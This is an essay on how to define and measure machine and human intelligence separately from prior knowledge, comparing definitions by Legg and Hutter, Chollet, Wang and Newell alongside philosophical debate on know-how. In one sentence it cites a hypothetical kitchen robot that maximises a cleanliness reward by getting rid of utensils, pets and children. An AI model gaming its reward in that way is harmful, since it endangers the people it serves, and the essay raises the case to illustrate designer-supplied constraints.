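# How to Define and Measure Intelligence Relative to What an Agent Already Knows

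## Why ability and knowledge have to be told apart

An intelligence test records how well a person, an animal or a machine does on a set of tasks. The result depends on both what the test-taker works out during the test and what it already knew. Psychologists have tried to separate the two since the first modern test, in 1905. AI researchers now face the same problem with systems whose makers can build in almost any amount of knowledge beforehand.

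Two machines might each solve 90 out of 100 puzzles, one after studying the answers to thousands of similar puzzles and the other without ever having seen a puzzle of the kind. Their scores don't show which is more intelligent, though many people would pick the second. The first machine may have only matched each puzzle to a stored answer. Or it may be at least as good as the second at solving unfamiliar puzzles, but the test didn't require it to. Pfister and Jud (2025) explain the general reason in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, which is that existing skill and intelligence can substitute for each other as long as a task has no unknown conditions.

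### Agents, tasks and what they start with

An agent is anything that perceives and acts towards goals, so both machines are agents, as are people and animals. An agent's environment is whatever it acts on and gets observations from. Here, the environment is a program that shows a puzzle, accepts an answer and reports whether the answer was right. A task is an environment together with a goal, so one environment can hold several tasks. For example, the same program could be used for solving every puzzle correctly or for solving as many as possible in ten minutes. Skill is the level of performance an agent reaches on one task. The score shows only that the two machines have equal skill on this task.

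In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) describe an agent and an environment that interact in repeated steps. At each step, the environment sends an observation and a reward, a number for how good the agent's present situation is, and the agent replies with an action. They use rewards because a tester cannot explain a goal in words to a dog, or to an arbitrary machine, and has to steer it with something like treats. As a result, when an agent does badly, the tester cannot easily tell whether it failed at the task or never found out what the task was.

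Their simplest illustration is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and zero or two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is to always guess "one". If each coin is instead biased to land heads 80 per cent of the time, two heads come up in 64 per cent of rounds and one head in only 32. An agent whose maker fixed the rule "always guess one" follows the best policy from the first round with fair coins, but wins less than a third of its rounds with the biased ones. An agent that starts without a rule wastes some rounds learning in either game, but with the biased coins it will eventually settle on "two" and win twice as often as the fixed-rule agent. A tester who used only fair coins would rank the fixed-rule agent first, because it loses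 no rounds to learning.

That rule is built-in knowledge, which an agent has before it meets the tested tasks, whether from design, training or evolution. The tosses that the other agent watches and learns from are its experience. The start of the test separates the two, so the prepared machine's answers are built-in knowledge even though it once had to learn them. The newcomer has some built-in knowledge too, since it could presumably count or recognise a mirror image even though it had never seen these puzzles. Both machines also used resources to reach 90, such as time, computation, attempts and money, which the score doesn't measure either.

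### The proposal and its four parts

Pfister and Jud, of the Lab42 research institute in Davos, hold that an agent is more intelligent the more efficiently it achieves diverse goals in diverse environments with little knowledge. They deliberately use "knowledge" in a loose, pragmatic sense that includes skills as well as facts and doesn't require what is known to be true. The prepared machine's skill at the puzzles and its stored answers therefore both count as knowledge.

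Their wording leaves unclear when the agent's knowledge should be measured. The sensible reading is before the test, because an agent that learns fast during the test knows more by the end, and it would be perverse to mark it down for that. Their own sketch of a test fits this reading, because they would never put an agent into the same world twice, where it could rely on what it had learned the first time.

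Efficiency means goal achievement per unit of some resource. It belongs in the definition because, as Legg and Hutter point out, an agent with unlimited time can solve a hard problem by trying a vast number of solutions, which takes little intelligence. Which of two systems is more efficient can depend on the resource being measured. In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 solved 87.5 per cent of a set of ARC-AGI puzzles, which consist of coloured grids, at an estimated computing cost of $3,460 a puzzle. A cheaper version solved 75.7 per cent at about $20 a puzzle. The cheaper version was far more efficient per dollar but less efficient per example grid, because both versions had the same examples to learn from.

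Goals and environments are easy to conflate, as in the coin game, where the environment provides the reward. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) separates them by using one probability distribution over goals and another over environments, then measuring an agent's expected performance across both. A variant of the measure adjusts for the computing effort spent. Judging how diverse the goals are requires deciding when two goals differ enough to count separately, since a hundred puzzles of one kind are close to a single goal repeated a hundred times.

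Using diverse environments raises a similar question, as well as the questions of who picks the environments and how much weight each should get. Chess shows why a single environment is not enough. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Legg and Hutter remark that if somebody changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it.

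The demand for little built-in knowledge is the most contested part. A tester has to decide whether knowledge should lower the score at all, then say what counts as knowledge and find out how much of it an agent had. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, and warns that developers can "buy" skill with prior knowledge or training data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by contrast, counts knowledge as a component of intelligence, next to reasoning. On that view, what the prepared machine learned from its studies counts toward its intelligence.

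Pfister and Jud do not say how to quantify efficiency or diversity, or how to weigh the parts against each other. Their argument did not need numbers, but anyone who has to rank the two machines needs them.

### Where the distinction comes from

Alfred Binet built the first modern intelligence test to find out whether a child was, in the language of the time, normal or retarded, as he explains in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (1905). He wanted to measure intelligence apart from schooling, so the examiner was to treat the child as "a complete ignoramus knowing neither how to read nor write" (reprinted by New Learning Online in *Binet's Intelligence Test*). But the thirty tasks included counting coins and defining words, which children learn from other people. The scoring partly protected the result by comparing each child with others of the same age.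 Age is a rough stand-in for prior knowledge as long as the children have grown up in similar ways, but machines have no comparable age.

In 1943 the psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced the terms still used for this distinction, fluid and crystallized ability. He described fluid ability as a general capacity to perceive relations between things, new or old, which grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized ability consists of long-established habits in a particular field, which fluid ability formed but which no longer depend on it. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, uses their letters to show that Cattell took much of this from Donald Hebb. Hebb had tested patients after brain surgery and found that some had normal or even improved scores after losing large parts of the frontal lobes. He concluded that a person may need intellectual power to arrive at a better way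 of responding, but not necessarily to keep using it.

Cattell added that intelligence tests measure the combined result of both abilities at every age. In the puzzle example, the newcomer's 90 must rest largely on fluid ability, while the prepared machine's 90 may rest entirely on crystallized ability. Combining the two does limited harm when testing people, because a person with a great deal of crystallized skill must once have had the fluid ability to acquire it. As Chollet observes, nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player has shown an ability to learn, whereas a chess program may show only that its programmers had that ability. This contrast with people is less clear for systems that learn, since they acquire some of their skill themselves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a network that learned a general method for modular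 addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) from individual examples. The network can apply the method after training but does not keep adapting it, and the paper classes this as crystallized understanding. The example does not settle whether a model can also find new principles on the spot.

By the early 2000s, the problem was that intelligence had too many definitions. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about 70 from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and looked for common features. Most of the definitions treat intelligence as a property of an agent interacting with an environment, relate it to success at some goal, and make it depend on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. Legg and Hutter condensed these features into the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and elsewhere turned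 this definition into a formula.

Legg and Hutter's summary has no term for knowledge, so the two machines come out level on the 100 puzzles however much each already knows. They could fairly answer that 100 puzzles are not a wide range, and that stored answers stop helping once the range is wide enough. This is a good answer for a chess computer, but a weaker one for a system whose preparation is as broad as the test.

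Some definitions in the collection already contained parts of the newer proposal. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had defined intelligence in terms of the best use of limited resources, Goertzel in terms of achieving complex goals in complex environments, and the AI researcher Pei Wang in terms of adaptation "with insufficient knowledge and resources". Long before anyone could build a prepared machine, psychologists had also disagreed about whether intelligence includes knowledge. V. A. C. Henmon wrote in 1921 that it included "knowledge possessed" as well as the capacity for knowledge, while Herbert Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity".

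Researchers have not settled on one definition since. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) still draws on several, including Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six definitions and prefers one based on prediction. He judges them by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's criteria for defining such a concept: the definition should be close enough to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful for further science, and simple. Carnap thought these criteria could make one definition more satisfactory than another, but that it made no sense to ask whether a definition was right or wrong. The knowledge-relative proposal can reasonably be judged by the same criteria, and exactness is the one it most needs to show it meets.

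### Description length

To define "little knowledge" exactly, a tester needs a measure of knowledge. The usual candidate is description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces a given object x. In symbols, K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }, where l(p) is the length of program p in bits and U is a fixed computer that can run any program.

A string of a million binary digits that just repeats 01 can be produced by the instruction "print 01 half a million times", which takes about 240 bits as ordinary text. A string that records a million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has no pattern to exploit, so the shortest program for it has to contain the whole string and is about a million bits long. Most strings are like the second one, because there are 2^n strings of n digits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n−10 bits. Fewer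 than one string in a thousand therefore has a description that saves more than ten bits.

The prepared machine's list of answers has a long description if the answers have nothing in common, but a short one if a single short rule generates them all, even if the machine stores the list line by line. Storage space therefore gives only an upper limit on description length. It is often the best limit available, because no program can compute K for every string. K also depends on the choice of U, but switching computers adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one imitate the other. Description length doesn't measure how useful information is, since the million coin tosses have an enormous description length and would help no agent with anything.

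### The steps of a measurement

Most standard tests are what Legg and Hutter call static: they pose one-off problems and count the right answers. A dynamic test gives feedback after each attempt and follows how the agent changes. Suppose the newcomer solved 12 of its first 20 puzzles and 78 of the remaining 80, while the prepared machine solved 18 of its first 20 and 72 of the rest. Both totals are 90, but only the newcomer's record shows learning. The flat record is still ambiguous, since an agent that grasped the principle on the first puzzle would produce one too. To tell that agent from the prepared machine, a tester has to know what each brought along. A full measurement therefore goes roughly like this:

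1. Choose a definition, and decide whether knowledge held beforehand should count against an agent.
2. Decide what counts as knowledge. Stored answers do. Tools within the agent's reach are a harder case.
3. Estimate how much of it each agent had before the test. Machines and people need different methods here.
4. Choose the goals and environments and fix their weights, preferably before seeing any results.
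5. Run the test, keeping a record of every attempt.
6. Measure how different the tasks were from one another, and how widely the successes spread over them.
7. Measure efficiency, and name the resource.
8. Combine the results into one score, or give a reason for leaving them separate.

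## Should built-in knowledge lower the score?

The choice of definition can reverse the result of a test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current AI models are generally intelligent because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under definitions that measure performance, but failed under one taken from psychologists' tests and another based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A single author picked the definitions, scored them and judged the claim, so somebody else might score a few of them differently. But the definitions measure different things, so more evidence about the models wouldn't resolve the conflict between them.

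The two machines each solved 90 of 100 puzzles, but people disagree about how the prepared machine's studies should affect its score. The studies could lower the score, leave it unchanged, raise the standard the machine has to meet, or count in its favour, and each of these answers has serious defenders.

### Lowering the score

The case for discounting built-in knowledge starts from the fact that a program's score can reflect its programmer's intelligence rather than its own. As with the chess program, a program that an engineer writes for one type of IQ-test question shows only that the engineer was intelligent. Chollet compares such a program to the ink and paper of a written proof.

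Even a program that does some of the work itself, by learning from examples, can become highly skilled without getting better at generalising. Chollet's example is a machine that stores every situation it has met together with a good response, and handles a new situation by finding the most similar one in store. It can generalise a little, to situations that closely resemble old ones. If its maker can generate unlimited examples, as with a video game, it can reach any level of skill. But the extra examples only fill gaps in its store. They don't improve its rule for judging similarity, which determines how far it can generalise.

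Chollet saw the same weakness in OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players in a version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found strategies within days that reliably beat it, which nobody could have predicted from the championship results.

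An agent has to start with some assumptions, because it can't learn from data without them. Chollet thinks people learn some things quickly because they are born with good assumptions. He asks testers to control for knowledge. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice on tasks they weren't told about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. A system with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes shouldn't take it, and one with less takes it at a disadvantage. Chollet exempts built-in assumptions that govern how an agent learns, which he counts as part of intelligence itself. He admits that the line between these and ordinary knowledge is partly a matter of judgement, because knowledge also makes learning easier.

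Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion without lowering the score for built-in knowledge. It defines intelligence as the capacity of a system "to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge is sufficient when the system knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and resources are sufficient when it has enough, mainly time, to carry out the procedure. By this definition, an ordinary program that alphabetizes names shows no intelligence, however long the list, because it has sufficient knowledge and resources. Deciding whether to trust a stranger does call for intelligence, because a person has too little of both to solve the problem perfectly.

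The opposite of intelligence is then a "constant and invariant ability", which Wang calls instinct in animals and computation in computers. Such an ability is often preferable. An instinctive system is simpler and more efficient when the environment hardly changes, and adapting doesn't help when the environment is completely unpredictable. Intelligence helps in between, when the environment changes slowly enough for past experience to be some guide.

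Applied to the puzzles, this removes some of the evidence about the prepared machine without penalizing it for what it knows. If the machine had stored 85 of the answers, it could show intelligence only on the other 15 puzzles, and it solved five of those. The newcomer had no stored answers and solved 90 out of 100. Wang would still hesitate to measure intelligence by these fractions, for two reasons. First, a fixed set of problems may not be able to test intelligence in machines at all. Second, Wang defines adaptation as the attempt to use past experience well, so an agent that adjusts sensibly and then fails because the world has changed has still adapted.

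### Leaving it alone

Legg and Hutter reject any such adjustment, although their argument is about computing resources and they don't apply it to knowledge. They consider resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If the limits are unavoidable, every agent is already subject to them and the definition need not mention them. If they are avoidable, because somebody invents a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Legg and Hutter also imagine a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a human. They think nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. They want AI researchers to pursue efficiency, but to measure it separately from intelligence.

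The reasoning is at least as natural for knowledge. Patients don't mark a doctor down for having gone to medical school.

Wang objects that every known intelligence test has a stated or implied time limit, and that people don't consider it intelligent to solve a problem by checking every possibility and picking the best. The first point is fairly weak, since the time limit may exist only for practical reasons, such as examiners' schedules. The second is harder to dismiss, since trying every solution takes time rather than intelligence.

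The better defence of judging performance alone is still that the test can cover a wide range of tasks. A handful of special-purpose algorithms might earn a computer a respectable IQ score, but they would fail on such a test. Legg and Hutter's measure also reflects learning speed indirectly, because a slow learner collects less reward along the way. Learning that took place before the test affects the score only through the agent's performance during it.

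### Raising the standard

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, offered a third view, in which an agent's intelligence depends on how well it uses the knowledge it has. In *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird (1989) describe an ideal agent, which they call a knowledge-level system. It has a body, goals and knowledge, and it follows one law: if it knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. There is no limit on how much it can know or how much of its knowledge it can use in a decision. A real system is intelligent to the degree that it approximates this ideal.

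In noughts and crosses, for example, a player can work out from the rules alone how never to lose. A child who knows the rules but still loses has therefore failed to use what they know, at least if knowing the rules counts as knowing what follows from them. A child who has never heard of the game has not failed in this way, because they had no knowledge of it to use.

It follows that an agent can be perfectly intelligent while knowing almost nothing. A thermostat might have the single goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees and know only that the heating makes the room warmer. If it always acts on that knowledge, it meets the standard in full. Rosenbloom and colleagues allow for such results by separating intelligence from generality, which they define as the range of goals an agent can have, of knowledge it can acquire and use, and of ways it can interact with its environment. The thermostat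 has hardly any generality. Many people will still feel that a definition that counts a thermostat as perfectly intelligent leaves out most of what intelligence is.

The best argument for Newell's view is an example that Legg and Hutter invented for another purpose. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note only by answering yes. After a dozen notes, any sensible player says yes every time. But the questioner has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Saying yes was still the intelligent choice, because intelligence depends on how an agent uses the information it has. Legg and Hutter deal with this by averaging over many environments, in which sensible choices succeed on the whole, while Newell's definition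 correctly counts yes as the intelligent choice even in this single case.

Its weakness is that the tester must find out what the agent knows. A student who gets a sum wrong either never knew the method or knew it and didn't apply it, and only the second counts against them. A tester who infers knowledge from behaviour by assuming that agents act on what they know cannot detect a failure to do so. The law also doesn't determine a choice when two goals conflict or when the agent's beliefs contradict each other, so many everyday situations have no ideal choice to compare with the agent's actual one.

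Knowledge does affect the result here, but in a different way than in Chollet's measure. If the prepared machine had stored all 100 answers and produced 90, it failed to use ten of them, while the newcomer may have done as well as its limited knowledge allowed. If the prepared machine had stored only 90 answers and produced them all, it performed perfectly.

### Counting knowledge in its favour

Psychologists who test people mostly treat knowledge as one of the things they are measuring. In the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, the leading theory of human cognitive abilities, acquired knowledge is one broad ability next to fluid reasoning, memory and others, with general intelligence at the top. This is partly because, as Chollet notes, psychologists judge a test's validity by whether it predicts things that people value, such as success at school, and knowledge helps people achieve those things.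 A lawyer who had to work out contract law from first principles for each client would do the job badly, even with remarkable reasoning ability.

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors based a definition of artificial general intelligence on this model. An AI system qualifies if it matches the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult. According to Aguilera Briones, Hendrycks and his co-authors applied their own tests to AI models and found a "jagged" profile. The models scored high where knowledge matters most but had critical weaknesses in basic functions such as storing long-term memories.

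A profile like that is more informative than any total. A tester can see from it that a system knows tax law very well but can't remember what its user told it yesterday. A total also depends on how the parts are weighted. Suppose one machine gets 95 for knowledge and 35 for everything else, and another gets 50 for both. If knowledge carries a tenth of the weight, the first machine totals 41 and the second totals 50. If knowledge carries half the weight, the first machine totals 65 and the second still totals 50. Psychologists can partly defend their weights by checking what the totals predict in people, but they can't assume that the same totals predict the same things in machines.

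Testing knowledge in a separate subtest also doesn't stop it from affecting scores on the other subtests. Someone who has practised hundreds of number series will do better on a test of number-series reasoning. This effect is tolerable in people because better problem-solvers are usually better learners too, but Wang warns that this isn't true of computers.

### Three awkward cases

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a giant table, which contains a sensible next line for every possible conversation so far. The machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a computer from a person by exchanging typed messages, but most people would say that it doesn't think. Because each entry depends on the whole conversation, the machine would even seem to learn. If the judge taught it a new word, it would use the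 word correctly ten minutes later. A test that tracks improvement would therefore expose the table no better than one that only counts right answers.

Legg and Hutter accept that a machine is intelligent if it succeeds across a huge range of environments, whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. The machine with the table rates even higher under Newell's definition, because it always finds the right entry and acts on it. It would also get a perfect score on a battery of psychologists' tests, provided the table covered the questions. Only under Chollet's and Wang's views, which consider more than performance, is it unintelligent, because everything it can do was there from the start and nothing about it ever changes.

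Accepting the table has little practical consequence, however, because nobody could build one. A ten-by-ten grid, with each cell in one of ten colours, allows 10^100 different pictures, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A tester should worry more about Chollet's nearest-match machine, which somebody could build because it needs only enough entries to cover the test.

The table is also a problem for discounting knowledge by description length. If a short, clever program generated every entry, a tester who lowers the score for each bit of description would penalise the table and the program about equally. Penalising storage space would distinguish them, but it would also penalise a sensible agent for saving a result to avoid working it out again.

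The second case is an agent that learns. Suppose a tester scores an agent by dividing the number of puzzles it solves by the units of relevant knowledge it had beforehand. On Monday the agent solves 60 puzzles with 10 units, so it scores 6. By Friday it has learned more and solves 80 puzzles with 20 units, so it scores 4. Its measured intelligence has fallen by a third, even though it now solves more puzzles.

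Measuring knowledge at the start of each test, as Wang also would, solves part of the problem, because what the agent learns during Monday's test then can't count against it on Monday. It does count on Friday, when the tester needs to consider what the agent learned. If the agent spent the week learning French, the tester should ignore that knowledge because it is irrelevant to the puzzles. But if it learned tricks for these puzzles, counting them against it is fair, because they explain the extra 20 it solved. Friday's lower score may still be misleading, since the last 20 puzzles were probably harder than the first 60 and simple division doesn't account for that.

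An agent that has learned how to learn is harder to score. Suppose it has learned to check each guess against the examples before answering, a habit that helps with every puzzle. If the agent had been built with this habit, Chollet could count it as part of intelligence. Because the agent learned it, the habit looks like a skill, and skills are knowledge in the pragmatic sense. The tester has to decide whether to count such habits as intelligence or knowledge and apply that decision to every agent, and the ranking may depend on the choice.

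Newell's definition has the same problem, and neither remedy fixes it. An adult who spends half an hour learning the rules of chess gains an enormous amount of implied knowledge about which moves win, but can use almost none of it. Learning the rules has therefore moved them further from the ideal, and the knowledge they can't use is clearly relevant. This problem doesn't arise if only performance counts, or if knowledge counts in an agent's favour.

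The third case compares a newborn with an experienced engineer. Dividing achievement by knowledge could rank the newborn first, because it achieves a little with almost no knowledge. That ranking isn't useful. Chollet's rule avoids it by excluding comparisons between agents whose starting knowledge differs so much, which is defensible but leaves the pair unranked. One could also look for a task on which the engineer's knowledge is irrelevant. This is possible when comparing two engineers from different fields, but hardly possible with a newborn, because an adult's control of their own hands helps with nearly every task.

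Judged by performance, the engineer is ahead of the newborn, as expected, but only if the test is short. Legg and Hutter add up an agent's rewards over its whole interaction with the environment. In a thirty-year test set in a country whose language neither spoke at the start, the newborn might well end up speaking it better. So the value of prior knowledge depends partly on the length of the test, even under a definition that never mentions prior knowledge.

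### When knowledgeable machines solve open problems

In 2026 AI models that had learned from vast amounts of text solved open mathematical problems, which is the most serious challenge so far to the view that knowledge should lower the score. The models could not have memorised solutions that nobody had found, so they are unlike the prepared machine with its stored answers. In 2019 Chollet likened the deep-learning models of the time to a machine that finds the nearest match, because they seemed to need examples packed densely around every situation they had to handle. He allowed that later methods might generalise more strongly. An open problem has no solved examples of its own, and solved examples of related problems may be few, so his comparison no longer fits the models that solved these problems.

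The results also make a crude discount for prior knowledge look perverse. It could rank a model that had read little mathematics and proved nothing new above one that had read a great deal and settled an old question. People don't talk about mathematicians this way. A great mathematician's strength rests on decades of reading, and a definition that excludes everything acquired may be too narrow to cover someone everyone calls brilliant. It would fail the first of Carnap's criteria, closeness to ordinary usage.

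Defenders of the discount reply that some problems stay open because they require a new idea, and others because nobody happened to know two distant techniques at once. For a system that has read nearly everything, the second kind may require only a small step beyond what it knows. The solution alone doesn't show how large that step was, which is what Chollet wants to measure, or which of two systems would do more with the same preparation. This reply seems right about comparisons. But defenders who make it accept that the systems did go beyond stored answers, which was the main thing in doubt about the prepared machine's score of 90.

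Wang's definition works best for open problems, which no system knows a sure way to solve. Solving one is therefore evidence of intelligence however much else the system has read, and that knowledge doesn't lower its score. Success alone isn't enough, because an unchanging program might find a proof by searching for long enough, without adapting to anything.

Open problems also weaken the case for measuring machines against people. When a machine solves a problem that no person has solved, there is no human score to compare it with, and a scale that tops out at a well-educated adult can't measure the difference. Chollet defends the human reference point because human tasks are the only range of tasks that researchers can meaningfully assess at present, though he doesn't think people are general in any absolute sense. People are good at finding the shortest route through a set of points, for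 example, but they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb when asked for the longest. Wang warns against building human peculiarities into the definition of intelligence, which would be like confusing the goal of flying with the goal of flying like a bird. Human knowledge is still useful as a common starting point for comparing two agents, since what people bring to a test is at least familiar.

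### Choosing by purpose

Chen recounts that Carnap found a similar confusion about probability, where scholars who criticised one another's definitions were often defining different things. Some meant the degree to which evidence confirms a statement, and others meant how often something happens in the long run. Carnap held that no broader concept covered both. Chen still hopes for a single definition of intelligence that applies to both people and machines. Wang thinks that the competing definitions set incompatible research goals and that none is simply wrong. The awkward cases support Wang's view, because someone who ranks the engineer above the newborn and someone who asks which of them learns faster from the same lessons don't disagree about any fact.

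The choice then depends on what the measurement is for. A hospital that wants software to read one kind of scan should judge it by performance. Chollet agrees that measuring skill is "perfectly appropriate" when handling the task as specified is the whole aim. If the scanner, the patients or the task may change, the hospital needs to know how the system copes with what its makers didn't foresee. In that case, Chollet's definition is more useful for comparing systems that start out alike, and Wang's is more useful for deciding which tasks count as evidence. Newell's definition suits a system's designers. Rosenbloom and colleagues used it to examine Soar, their own design for a generally intelligent program, and found that Soar dealt adequately with knowledge of how to act but that significant questions remained about its memory for events and facts. A psychologist's profile is one of the best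 tools for describing where a machine falls short of an educated person, as long as nobody gives the total score too much weight.

Some people who choose a definition of intelligence also profit from the result. A company whose model was trained on most of the internet has a reason to prefer a definition that gives credit for knowledge gained in training. That doesn't make the definition wrong, but Aguilera Briones argues that anyone adopting a public standard should examine who wrote it, who gains from it and who may revise it. Testers can guard against bias by choosing a definition before they see any scores. They can also report skill, prior knowledge and experience separately, so that readers who care only about performance can ignore the other two figures.

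## What counts as knowledge: facts, skills and tools

Before testers can report an agent's prior knowledge as a separate figure, they have to decide what counts as knowledge. In everyday speech, knowledge mostly means facts that a person can state when asked, such as the date of a battle. That meaning is too narrow for testing machines. *The Expertise Level* (Fulbright, 2022) recounts how AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2017, reached expert strength at chess after only a few hours of playing against itself. Its makers gave it the rules but no advice. It has no list of openings and no maxim such as "castle early". Instead, it has a neural network, which is a large set of numbers adjusted by training. Given a position, the network estimates who is winning and which moves look promising.

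Nearly everything AlphaZero knows about chess is in the trained weights of its neural network. If a tester reset those weights to random numbers, the program would play like a beginner. A tester who counted only stated facts would miss this knowledge, finding only the rules of chess and concluding that AlphaZero knew as much as someone who had just read them.

### The pragmatic view

This case counts as knowledge in Pfister and Jud's pragmatic sense, which covers anything stored in an agent that makes it more likely to reach its goals, whether or not anyone could put it into words. One way to apply this is a deletion test, in which we check whether the agent would do worse on the tested tasks, on average, if the item were removed. The trained network clearly passes for chess. A memorised phone number doesn't, although it would pass if the task were to phone somebody.

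An item of knowledge doesn't have to be true. A sailor can find the ship's position by treating the sky as a sphere that turns around the earth, even though it isn't one. The item also doesn't have to be a fact or a skill. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) describes a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, which could maximise its reward by getting rid of the utensils, the pets and the children. Its designer has to tell it beforehand what it must not do. Those prohibitions are knowledge in the pragmatic sense if the goal is to clean the kitchen without harming the family.

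Muscles also help people reach goals, so "stored" has to be defined in a way that excludes them. In *Skill*, Stanley and Williamson (2017) compare two people who lift weights with the same technique, one managing 100 pounds and the other 150. The lifters are equally skilled and differ only in strength. A faster processor is the machine equivalent of strength, and a tester should record it as a resource.

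### An argument over knowing how

The pragmatic view puts facts and skills in one category, but philosophers have argued for about eighty years over whether they belong together. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked the doctrine that acting intelligently means first considering some truth about what to do and then applying it. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to follow it.

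More instruction wouldn't necessarily help. In another example, which Ryle took from Lewis Carroll, a pupil understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher tells him that if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this as one more truth but still can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher could go on adding truths forever without helping, because the pupil lacks the ability to draw the inference.

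Ryle's regress argument generalises the point. Suppose every intelligent act is intelligent because the person first considered some truth. People can consider truths well or badly, for example by thinking of a relevant or an irrelevant maxim. So considering a truth intelligently would require an earlier act of intelligent consideration, which would require another, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something doesn't reduce to knowing that something is the case. He also thought that knowing how comes first, since people have to know how to find things out before they can discover any facts.

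Most philosophers accepted this until 2001, when Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out their reply to the regress. The regress argument assumes that whenever people do something, they use knowledge of how to do it, which is plausible only for things they do on purpose. A clown who tumbles uses such knowledge, but a clumsy person who trips doesn't. The argument also assumes that people can't use a fact without considering it, yet someone leaving a room turns the doorknob without thinking about how doors work. And if considering a fact can happen automatically, it requires no further know-how, so the regress stops.

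Stanley and Williamson's positive case starts from grammar. "Mary knows where her piano is" means that she knows an answer to the question of where it is. Likewise, "Mary knows how to swim" means that there is a way of swimming that she knows is a way for her to swim. But if an instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells Mary "you could swim like that", she knows such a fact and may still be unable to swim. Stanley and Williamson answer that she has to grasp the fact in a practical way, which they call a practical mode of presentation.

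Critics suspect that this phrase just reintroduces know-how under another name, and Glick argues in *Practical modes of presentation* (2015) that it can't solve the problem. Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify it by comparing a practical grasp to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps the system can already carry out. The linguistic evidence is also disputed, since Russian has a separate verb for being able to do something, and that verb never takes a "how" or "that" clause.

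The regress has also returned in a new form. A driver who remembers to check the blind spot while reversing acts intelligently without deciding to remember. If every intelligent performance, deliberate or not, draws on know-how, then so does recalling the right fact at the right moment, and the regress can start again. Defenders of Stanley and Williamson reply that a performance can be evidence of knowledge without being guided by it, as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. Ryle's original regress has a good answer, but the two sides still don't agree on how to solve the problem of the well-informed non-swimmer.

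The measurement hardly depends on which side is right. Both agree that the good chess player has something that the reciter lacks. Whether it is a special way of grasping facts or something other than facts, it is stored in the player, took practice to acquire, and helps win games, so the tester needs to count it. There is good reason not to build a test on Stanley's account, which rests on how people talk about know-how. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stanley himself concedes that the account might not fit the findings of cognitive science.

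Ryle's examples do affect how a tester should look for knowledge. Questioning an agent would overrate the reciter and underrate a fine cook who can't explain what she does. Ryle also distinguished museum possession of knowledge from workshop possession. Someone may be able to reel off the distance from Oxford to Henley in a list, but be unable to use it to work out how far Oxford is from a village on the way. The deletion test counts only workshop possession, because losing a fact that the agent can't use makes no difference to its results. (Newell's definition would need both, since it compares what an agent knows with what it uses.)

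### Hard cases inside the agent

Reflexes and instincts count as built-in knowledge when they serve the tested goals, because they pass the deletion test even though they come from evolution rather than learning. To separate a reflex from the body that carries it out, a tester can ask whether the same body could have responded differently. A foal's legs could move in other ways, so the pattern of movements that gets it to its feet within hours of birth is knowledge, and the legs are equipment. Instincts that all the test-takers share don't affect their ranking, so whether to count instincts matters mostly when comparing people or animals with machines.

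Drilled habits also count as knowledge. Ryle contrasted drill, which teaches a circus seal to perform a trick blindly, with training, which teaches a recruit to read maps and correct his own mistakes. Both teach something useful, but the seal's trick helps with only one task, so the difference will show when the tasks change.

Search heuristics are rules of thumb about where to look for a solution. If a chess player has 30 legal moves at each turn, looking ahead four moves, two for each side, means examining 30^4 = 810,000 lines of play. A rule that keeps only the five most promising moves at each step reduces this to 5^4 = 625. The rule removes more than 99.9 per cent of the work, so it counts as knowledge even though it states no fact about any particular position. A tester should then try the rule on other kinds of task to find out how widely it applies. "Look at captures first" helps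 only in games like chess, whereas "try the quickest option first" helps almost anywhere and may belong to the agent's general way of thinking.

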